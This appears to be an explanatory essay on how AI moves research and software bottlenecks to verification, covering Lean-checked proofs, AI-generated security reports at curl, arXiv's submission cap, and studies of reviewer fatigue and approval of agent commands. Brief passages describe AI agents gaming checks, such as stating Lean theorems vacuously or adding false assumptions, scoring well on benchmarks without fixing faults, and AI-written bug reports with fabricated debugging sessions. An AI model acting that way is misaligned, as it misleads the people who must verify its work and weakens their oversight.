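In the sciences, the slowest check is often an experiment. For *AI in Science* (2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

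If a laboratory comes up with four hypotheses a month and tests all four, it has no backlog. If AI increases the number of hypotheses to eight a month but the number of tests only to five, 36 untested hypotheses will pile up in a year.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for science funders and policymakers. A longer list of ideas does little harm if scientists can tell which ones deserve a test, but it becomes expensive when they can only find out by running the experiment. The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, and Google has a commercial interest because it sells AI.

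Some research is cheap to check because automated tests can score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train deception and nine other faults out of a language model. The agents trained the model for about 30 minutes per attempt and then scored it on public benchmarks, so no person had to judge each idea. Their best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. A method can do well on a benchmark without fixing the fault, so Chen and colleagues also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on larger models. They contrast this with research that only people can judge, where people may miss an agent's errors.

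### Proofs that a computer can check

Checking costs the least in mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a prose draft of the proof ran past 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one person would need more than twelve working years to read it. But Alpöge also posted the proof in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs, and it compiled within hours.

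A mathematician using Lean writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the whole proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and assumptions, however long the proof is and whoever wrote it.

Writing the Lean code used to be the expensive part. Lean needs every step of a proof, including the obvious ones that proofs for human readers skip, and it starts from the small part of published mathematics that people have already put into code. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* notes that mathematicians had expected formalizing that theorem alone to take years. Agents have made the work much cheaper. In the spring of 2026, agents translated two research results into Lean for about $6,300 and $15,000 in model fees. *A Beginner's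 Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, by Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, offers a basic set of prompts for formalizing papers of up to 150 pages that rely on little outside Lean's standard library.

People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they meant. Lean's natural numbers, for example, include no negatives, so Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0. If an agent uses natural numbers to state that a bank balance never falls below zero, Lean will accept a one-line proof that uses no facts about how the account works. An agent can also add an assumption that is never true, which lets it prove any conclusion.

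How long this takes depends on the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The Lean version is about as short, and anyone who learns a little notation can compare the two in minutes. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare the intermediate steps of Anthropic's proof with the papers it drew on. Some steps covered only special cases or used different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated was a mathematical error, but a mathematician who wanted to reuse one of those steps would have to check what it covers.

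Statements in physics can take much more work to check, because people first have to agree on how to define the physical theory. When OpenAI's AI produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces inside atomic nuclei, the company appointed physicists who examined and affirmed the Lean version. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that the 1,147-page written proof had not yet been released.

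Projects built around Lean also divide the checking between software and people. Lean's public leaderboard verifies solutions automatically, but people review each new problem before it is added. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI translated into Lean, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

The human part of checking can lag far behind the agents' work. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since retracted three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error. Xena considers Lean code valuable evidence but warns that AI-written code needs some tests first, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers. Lean itself has had a bug that affected the soundness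 of its kernel.

### A correct proof with unclear consequences

Even when the proof is correct and proves the intended statement, someone has to work out what follows from it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with proofs checked in Lean. Lattice cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, and cryptographers designed it to withstand quantum computers. Most web browsers already support ML-KEM, a US standard based on it.

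The main result is a faster quantum attack on lattices with a certain algebraic structure. ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA use the same structure, which raised the question of whether they were still safe. That question could not be answered using Lean. Anthropic had given the results to several cryptographers on November 16. Two weeks later, their panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

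The difficulty lies in what the theorem covers. It describes how the cost of the attack grows as the lattice gets larger. If *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components stays fixed, the cost grows roughly like this:

*n*^(*c* × log *n*), for some constant *c*

Earlier attacks need exponentially more operations as *n* increases, so the new one needs fewer than they do when *n* is large enough. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, *n* is 256, but *c* depends on the number of components and can be enormous. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the new attack to break the smallest versions of the standards, which is vastly more than the old attacks need. Taking *c* to be 1 and using logarithms to base 2 would give only 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, operations, a number that large projects on ordinary computers have reached. The standards also become more secure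 by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so growth in the number of components matters more to their users than the growth in *n* that the theorem describes.

The panel used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate the resources it would need, but its advice depended on judgments about the future. It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will threaten real systems. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and standardizing more alternatives. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised companies that use the standards to do nothing for now, and expected sorting out the consequences to take weeks or months. NIST, the US standards agency, said on December 3 that it remained confident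 in its standards.

Readers of the papers have to do some checking themselves. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that a correct formal proof doesn't establish every published claim, and links to Anthropic's list of places where the Lean code differs from the papers.

Anthropic also told the panel that it had found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. No proof checker can verify a statement like that, because the statement's value depends on how hard Anthropic looked. The panel asked AI companies to disclose what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they put into each.

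## Who pays when the reviewer did not ask for the work?

A company that uses an agent pays for both the tokens and the review, but someone who sends agent-written work to a stranger pays only for the tokens and leaves the stranger with the cost of the review. Economists call a cost that falls on someone outside the decision an externality, such as the cost to downstream towns of cleaning water that a factory has polluted. The sender has little reason to check the agent's work first, because the receiver will have to check it anyway.

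### A $5 report and a $300 review

Suppose someone uses an agent to find security flaws in an open-source program and report them to its maintainers. Each report costs the sender $5 in tokens. The maintainers take three hours to assess it, which costs $300 at $100 an hour. If the flaw is real, fixing it is worth $2,500 to the project and its users, and the project pays the sender a $500 bounty.

The project therefore gains $2,000 from each genuine report, before counting review time, and breaks even if 15% of reports are genuine (300/2,000). The sender breaks even at 1% (5/500). If between 1% and 15% of reports are genuine, the sender makes money while the project loses it.

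At 5%, for example, 100 reports earn the sender $2,000 and cost the project $20,000. The sender could test each report before sending it. If a test takes $50 of the sender's time and catches every false report, testing all 100 would cost $5,000 and save the project $28,500 in review time. But the sender would still collect only five bounties and would lose $3,000 overall.

In practice, the gap between the cost of producing findings and the cost of reviewing them can be wider. Contrast Security, which sells security tools, paid $315 for an AI scan of its own 1.8-million-line application and got 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, according to Contrast (quoted in Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). Each finding cost 9 cents to produce and would cost $36 to review. Contrast would pay for both the scan and the review, so it has a reason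 to filter the findings first. A stranger who ran the same scan on an open-source project would pay only the $315.

### Bug reports at curl

Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free data transfer tool with billions of installations. In July 2025, he estimated that each security report took three or four of the security team's seven members half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 person-hours in total. Many reports at the time were made up by AI. One attributed the problem to a function that did not exist and included a fabricated debugging session.

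curl stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026, but the reports kept coming. In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Invented reports had almost disappeared, though, and 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI.

Developers from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. The improvement is therefore more likely due to better AI tools than to the end of curl's bounty. The higher volume also suggests that many senders want something besides money, such as public credit for finding a flaw.

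Better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist, but has to work out whether a real oddity in the code endangers anyone. By May, curl was getting more than one report a day, according to a Stenberg post quoted in Willison (2026). Stenberg wrote in a weekly email that it got about ten a day during one week in October. Based on the 2025 estimate, ten reports would take at least 15 hours, and most of the team does not work on curl full time.

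The maintainers have tried several ways to cope, including refusing all vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, reports that no emergency came up during the break and no company bought a support contract to stay covered. The maintainers expected many reports in August, but Stenberg counted only seven in the first week. A month is too short to show that refusing reports is safe, since someone may still discover that attackers used a flaw that July.

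In October, the curl project began asking people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, expects this to spread the work among more people without reducing it, and accepts that attackers will learn of these flaws earlier. Dismissing minor flaws would not work, because if curl refuses to list a real vulnerability in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws, the finder can appeal and someone else will list it.

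Other projects restrict code contributions. Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the emulator QEMU did the same in 2025. The drawing-software company tldraw began closing all pull requests from outsiders in January 2026. curl accepts AI-assisted code but now allows each contributor only two open pull requests at a time.

### Real flaws and slow repairs

People who dislike AI often tell Stenberg to ignore these reports. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, answers that most of them are accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw because AI found it does not make curl's users any safer. Attackers can run the same tools. Several people often report the same flaw to curl, which suggests that an attacker could find it too.

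A project that refuses reports of flaws found by AI can miss serious ones. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic reported a flaw to curl that was only the third since 2021 that the project rated as high severity. The maintainers brought their next release forward by a few weeks to fix it, along with 21 less serious vulnerabilities. Had they refused the report, curl's users would have remained exposed until someone else found the flaw.

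curl then asked Anthropic to scan the rest of its code. The scan produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities, and the maintainers confirmed five, as Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last report had the problem backward, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The 11% confirmation rate is not directly comparable with the spring's 15–16%, because curl had since raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability.

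The value of small fixes determines whether this scan was worth curl's time. At $300 per report, assessing all 45 would cost $13,500. If each of the five vulnerabilities were worth $2,500 to fix, the 36 bugs would need to be worth only about $28 each for the project to break even. But Anthropic had rated 44 of the findings low severity, and the maintainers rated the other one low. If fixing a low-severity vulnerability is worth $500, each bug has to be worth about $306, and many of the bugs had probably never affected a user.

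Within two weeks, the maintainers had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems. Few projects seem to work that fast. Help Net Security reported that by May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Anthropic and six security firms had assessed 1,752 of the possible flaws that the model rated most serious, and more than 90% were real. According to The Next Web, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,726 flaws confirmed as real, or about 6%.

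That count dates from when the project was a couple of months old and Anthropic still had more flaws to disclose. It is hard to tell how many flaws maintainers have fixed since. After five months, the security firm VulnCheck found many discrepancies in Anthropic's published data, which covered only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had found.

Anthropic paid for a lot of checking before it sent its reports, but a backlog built up anyway. Maintainers still have to understand each flaw, fix it and release a new version. They may also face a deadline they did not choose, because whoever finds a flaw usually keeps it private for only about 90 days.

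Some of this work may be temporary. A developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, said in a reply to *High-Quality Chaos* that AI was clearing out a long backlog of bugs, some more than ten years old. The developer expects fixing them now to mean fewer emergencies later. Stenberg is less sure when the surge of reports will end, because the tools keep improving and developers keep adding flaws.

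### arXiv's monthly cap

arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that authors post before peer review), relies on volunteers to screen submissions. It received 40,363 papers in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. These led to nearly 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. From October 1, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap while it looks for better rules.

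The case for the cap is that a few people cause much of the work. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. This also burdens other authors, who neither submitted the bad papers nor have to read them, because their own papers can wait days or weeks.

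Even so, arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That is 4% more than in September, compared with an average monthly increase of just under 3% over the previous two years. The cap may still have stopped some papers, and one month is too little to judge it by. The cap does nothing if the growth comes from many people who each submit one or two papers. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by having different co-authors submit their papers, because the limit applies only to the submitter.

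Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap makes the amount of science on arXiv depend on moderators' time. A researcher who uses agents to produce five sound papers in a month has to hold back three, and rejected papers also count toward the limit. This is a drawback, but so is the delay to everyone else's papers if moderators can't keep up.

### Workslop in offices

Office workers also get AI-made work that they have to repair. In 2025, BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab named this "workslop", meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, published in *Harvard Business Review*, found that 40% had received workslop in the previous month. Recipients estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they got at work and that each case took nearly two hours to deal with. The researchers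 estimated the cost at $186 a month per affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

These numbers come from people's recollections, and recipients often have to guess whether a colleague used AI. The survey also didn't compare this work with the bad work colleagues sent each other before AI, so some of the $9 million cost probably predates AI. BetterUp sells coaching to employers, so it benefits if they think they have a problem. The figures also don't fit together especially well. At $35 an hour, $186 covers the time spent on fewer than three cases a month. If those cases were 15.4% of the work an employee received from colleagues, the employee would receive less than one piece of work per working day.

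The total is plausible, though. At that wage, it comes to about five hours a month, and respondents in the JetBrains survey reported spending 1.6 hours a week, or about seven hours a month, on material they suspected was AI-generated. The seven hours include time spent on good material.

Workslop should be easier to stop than bad reports from strangers. The recipient usually knows the sender and can send the work back. They also share an employer, which pays for the wasted hours and can tell the sender to check work before sending it.

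### Making senders bear more of the cost

Most remedies for unrequested work also burden people who check their work carefully.

| Remedy | Who bears the burden | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions | Productive senders, including careful ones | arXiv's total rose 4% in the first month |
| Refundable deposit | Senders with little money | Neither curl nor arXiv has tried it |
| Reputation, such as endorsements and bans | Newcomers | People banned by curl could open new accounts |
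| Proof of testing | Senders, mostly in tokens | Invented reports to curl nearly vanished as working demonstrations became common |
| Disclosure of AI use | Honest senders | Reporters to curl soon stopped admitting it |

Disclosing AI use looks the least useful. Stenberg added a question about it to curl's report form, and people answered honestly for only three or four reports. By October 2026, every report the project received involved some use of AI, so even an honest answer would not help a maintainer decide what to read first.

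Reputation works better when a new identity is hard to get. In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. But staff have to find a bad paper before they can ban anyone, and a critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) doubts that they can do this on a large scale.

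A deposit would change the sender's calculation most directly. In the example with the $5 reports, suppose the sender deposits $64, which the project keeps if the report is wrong. Both sides then break even when about 12% of reports are genuine. Someone whose agent is right 5% of the time would lose money and stop sending reports. The project would save the time spent reviewing them but miss the five genuine flaws in every hundred that person would have sent. It would also have to handle money and settle disputes, and some skilled researchers could not afford to take part.

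Requiring proof of testing seems more practical for software. A sender can attach a small program that triggers the flaw, and the maintainers can run it themselves. Writing one used to be hard, but Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two, so the rule would add little work for honest senders. But it would not have spared curl most of the work from Anthropic's scan, because those reports came with such programs and 36 of the 45 still described ordinary bugs. A program can show that curl misbehaves under some strange combination of settings, but a maintainer still has to judge whether anyone would use that combination.

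## How does constant reviewing affect the reviewer?

Many people who review agents' work feel drained by it, and some studies suggest that they check less carefully as time goes on. This may be because they are tired, but it may also be because they are bored or have learned that the agent is usually right.

Psychologists studied similar problems in radar operators, pilots and airport screeners long before coding agents existed. They found that attention declines during a long watch, that people check reliable machines less, that they often miss rare targets, and that switching between tasks slows them down.

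### Long watches

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a shift. In his experiment, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in one-second steps for two hours. They had to press a key whenever the pointer made a double jump, which happened twelve times every half hour. They missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, but only slightly more after that. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

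In Mackworth's experiment, a double jump was over in a moment, but code stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and reading X-rays. So Mackworth's result is probably more relevant to a developer watching an agent run than to one reading a finished pull request.

### Checking what is usually right

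In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's classic 1993 experiment on automation complacency, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They had to step in when the system missed a fault. They caught 82% of its failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all of them.

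Complacency therefore seems to depend on having something else to do. Developers usually have another task, since the main attraction of an agent is that they can do other work while it runs.

### Rare faults

As agents make fewer errors, reviewers may get worse at catching those that remain. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in radiologists, airport security officers and drivers.

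Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 changes, of which 500 are faulty, and misses 7% of the faults, so 35 get through. If the agent improves until only 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, but the reviewer now misses 30% of the faults, three get through. The software is much safer, although the reviewer catches a smaller share of the faults.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, explain that people can still tell targets apart about as well as before, but want more evidence before reporting one. Some of this is reasonable. Let *p* be the share of changes that are faulty, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a missed fault. To keep the expected cost as low as possible, a reviewer should flag a suspicious sign if it is at least this many times as likely to appear in a faulty change as in a sound one:

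(1 − *p*)/*p* × *F*/*M*

If half of all changes are faulty and both errors are equally bad, this threshold is 1. If only 1% are faulty, it rises to 99. But if missing a fault is also 100 times as bad as raising a false alarm, it falls back to about 1. Demanding more evidence as faults get rarer is therefore sensible when a missed fault would do little harm, but dangerous when it would do a lot.

The effect may be weaker in code review than in the laboratory. In several experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, it appeared only when people were told whether their answers were right, whereas a code reviewer may not learn of a missed fault for months, if ever.

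The effect is also hard to prevent. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that helped was adding short periods with many targets and feedback, which also caused more false alarms.

### Switching between tasks

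Rogers and Monsell (1995) had people alternate between two simple tasks with letters and digits. Switching tasks slowed the next response by roughly a fifth of a second, and some of the delay remained even when people had more than a second to prepare.

Programmers have more to remember, so they take longer to get back to work after an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber (2011) analyzed 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers interrupted while editing code resumed within a minute only 10% of the time.

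Suppose a developer has 12 ten-minute reviews to do and needs another ten minutes to get back into other work after each interruption. Doing the reviews one at a time takes four hours, while two batches take two hours and 20 minutes. But batching makes colleagues wait longer, and an hour of uninterrupted review may strain the reviewer's attention. Some of the developers whom Newman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues interviewed for *Level Up!* said they now switch between tasks more often, while others considered this a normal part of the job.

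### How fast people can review code

In 2006, Jason Cohen of Smart Bear, which sold code review software, published a study of 2,500 reviews at the network equipment maker Cisco. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Cohen recommended reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Kemerer and Paulk (2009) studied programmers on a training course who reviewed their own code. Those who read at most 200 lines an hour caught more than half of the defects.

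A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour needs about 18 minutes for a pull request of 61 lines, the recent median at He and colleagues' company. Reviewers there had about 1.6 times as many requests to read as in early 2025, and the median request was 1.7 times as long. To review them all in the same total time as before, someone who used to read 200 lines an hour would have to read about 560 an hour, which is faster than Cohen recommends. This estimate is rough because the median is a poor guide to the length of the longest requests.

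These studies are weak evidence for a speed limit. Cohen did not know how many defects each change contained, so a fast review may have found few defects because the code had few. Finding defects also slows a reviewer down, because each one takes time to understand and describe. Both studies predate coding agents, whose mistakes may be quicker or slower to find than people's.

### Approving an agent's commands

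By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer acceptance rate of 97% and says 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

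Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate is not by itself evidence of carelessness. Suppose a command takes half a minute to understand and a dangerous one would waste ten hours of work. By Lijo's rule, reading the commands is worth the time only if at least one in 1,200 is dangerous. If a dangerous command could destroy a database that took 1,000 hours to build, reading them is worthwhile even if only one in 120,000 is dangerous.

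Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people would notice a dangerous command. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

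This looks like fatigue, but the early and late figures come from different people, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Testers who reached 50 requests quickly may have been less careful from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. And Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

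Even if fatigue caused the whole decline in refusals, from 17% at the start of a session to 5% after 50 requests, it would explain few of the misses. If testers had refused 17% of the dangerous commands throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143, preventing 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. The share would be larger in long sessions, but even if every dangerous command came after 50 requests, the decline would account for only about one miss in eight.

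People seem to review an agent's plans more carefully than its requests for permission. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans are probably wrong more often, and rejecting one is a normal way to steer the agent. Still, the gap suggests that users save their attention for decisions where it matters.

Experienced users also supervise the agent differently. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions. By their 750th session, the figure was above 40%, according to Blockchain News, but they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek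 Courier, suggests that users gradually come to trust the agent, but that some may have preferred fewer prompts and learned to change the default settings. The rise in interruptions doesn't necessarily mean closer supervision, since a user who gets no permission requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it.

### Experiments on reviewing agents' code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another third, it had a fault that made the provided checks fail. In the rest, the code passed the checks but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case.

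Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden faults for which the researchers had results. They knew the checks covered only basic functions, and faults were far from rare, so neither the prevalence effect nor a long run of good results explains why they missed so many. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 on the others, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

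Seeing the agent fail may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed half of the hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so this is weak evidence.

Some reviewers spend longer on code if they think AI wrote it. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, but some parts were labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labeled parts longer, up to 60% longer in one complex section.

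Participants' eyes moved across the labeled code in jumps of about the same length, which Khojah and colleagues take to mean that participants read it no more thoroughly. That is debatable, because looking at a line for longer can also be careful reading. The researchers did not measure how many faults participants found. Participants also reviewed only four short files, so the study provides little evidence about the effects of reviewing agents' work for months.

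### The same reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the best data on longer-term effects. It compares the first and second halves of the reviews done by each of 400 people, all of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-made pull requests in open-source projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half to 36.8% in the second. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%.

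Yu and colleagues think these results best fit habituation, in which people stop inspecting work closely after many good experiences. They argue that fewer comments mean less inspection, whereas reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more requests but inspect them just as closely. But if the agents' code improved, reviewers would have less to criticize, so approvals would rise and comments would fall even if everyone reviewed as carefully as before. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

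*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) also found that as the use of agents grew in open-source AI projects, people wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, on both AI-made and other pull requests. Trust in agents can't easily explain the decline for human-written code, which suggests that reviewers were short of time or energy. But some of the pull requests that looked human-written probably contained undetected AI code.

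Some reviews contain no real assessment. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to the files that tell agents how to work and found that 18.9% of human comments merely approved the change. Without a figure from before agents, we can't tell whether such approvals have become more common.

### How reviewers feel

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 322 developers answered questions about how code review had changed since AI began writing code. Fifty-six percent agreed with the statement "I feel more mentally drained by code review than before", while 24% disagreed. Slightly fewer (53%) agreed that they had less patience and focus for review, while 19% disagreed. One developer in the interviews "no longer had patience to sit and read line by line".

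One reason may be that reviewers can no longer rely on a colleague's track record. Another developer used to check code less rigorously if it came from a colleague whose work was usually good. Now that any colleague might submit code they have barely read, this developer reviews everything as if an intern had written it.

Respondents had to remember how they felt before. Only about 9% of those invited to the survey responded, and developers frustrated with review may have been more likely to take part. More respondents agreed than disagreed that they felt more pressure to review quickly, and that pressure could itself be draining.

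A broader survey found fewer people with serious fatigue. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 full-time workers in the United States by researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced brain fry, which the researchers defined as "mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools" beyond a person's cognitive capacity. In software development the figure was 18%, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

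The definition of "AI brain fry" combines using AI with supervising it, and people who say they have it must judge for themselves what caused their fatigue. Particle.news' *Harvard Study Finds 'AI Brain Fry' Affecting 14% of Heavy AI Users* separately reports that people whose work involved a lot of AI oversight had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload, though they may also have had more demanding jobs.

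### How much review developers want

Developers do not necessarily dislike review. For *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent the previous week and how they would divide an ideal one. The developers spent about 5% of their time on code review and wanted to spend slightly more. In *What are code reviews even for?* (2026), Brian Houck, who worked on the study, puts the ideal at about 7% and argues that asking developers to review more is unsustainable.

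Seven percent of a 40-hour week is just under three hours. The median developer in the 2026 survey by Newman and colleagues reported reviewing for six to ten hours a week, two to three and a half times that. The comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because Newman and colleagues invited only people who had recently commented on a pull request. But Kumar and colleagues asked their question before agents were common, and developers might want less review now that they learn less from it about their colleagues' work.

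Developers in the 2024 survey who spent more time on review than they wanted were slightly less satisfied with their week, but not measurably less productive. The evidence for the link with satisfaction is weak because Kumar and colleagues tested 16 activities at once.

### Is it fatigue?

When reviewers become less careful, the right remedy depends on the cause. Shorter shifts help a tired reviewer, but not one who trusts the agent too much. If the agent has become more reliable, spending less time on each review may be appropriate.

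| Cause | What should restore scrutiny | Does review of human-written code suffer too? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Rest | Yes |
| Boredom | A change of task | Yes, if it is as monotonous |
| Reasonable trust | Evidence that the agent has become less reliable | No |
| Complacency | Seeing the agent fail, perhaps only briefly | No |

Tiredness alone doesn't explain the evidence well. In the projects that Yu and colleagues studied, the approval rate for agent-made requests rose from 30.7% in January 2025 to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written ones fell from 37.8% to 29.1% in June. Tired reviewers would presumably have become more lenient with both. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice and feedback evidently mattered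 more than any tiredness from the first round.

Reasonable trust doesn't explain everything either. Someone who deliberately skips a check to save time should be less sure of the result, but most participants who missed a hidden fault were confident that their code met the requirements.

None of these studies can separate the causes. To do that, researchers would need to test the same reviewers on agent-written and human-written code with known faults, at different times and before and after breaks. They would also need to record how long the reviewers spend reading and how often the agent is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests doing part of this by planting known errors in agents' work and tracking whether users disagree with the agent less often over time.

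A company could run a basic version itself. To detect a decline as large as the one from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment, it would need to plant roughly 100 faults early in review sessions and 100 late, or four per reviewer if it had 50 reviewers. It would have to make sure that nobody merged the planted faults by accident, and spread them thinly. If 1% of 20,000 changes were already faulty, planting 200 more faults among them would double the number of faulty changes, and reviewers who expect more faults may look harder for them.

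## What happens to the quality of oversight when review is the bottleneck?

When agents produce more work than even rested, attentive reviewers can check, a team can let the queue grow, add reviewers, read less of each item, or merge some items unread. A longer queue delays the work, and more reviewers cost money. Reading less or merging items unread avoids both problems but lets more faults through.

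### Twice the output, four times the escaped defects

Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for review, and one item in five contains a fault. As in Lijo's model of review time, the chance of missing a fault shrinks exponentially as the reviewer reads on. If a fault takes 40 minutes to find on average, someone who reads an item for *t* hours misses this share of the faults:

share missed = exp(−1.5 × *t*)

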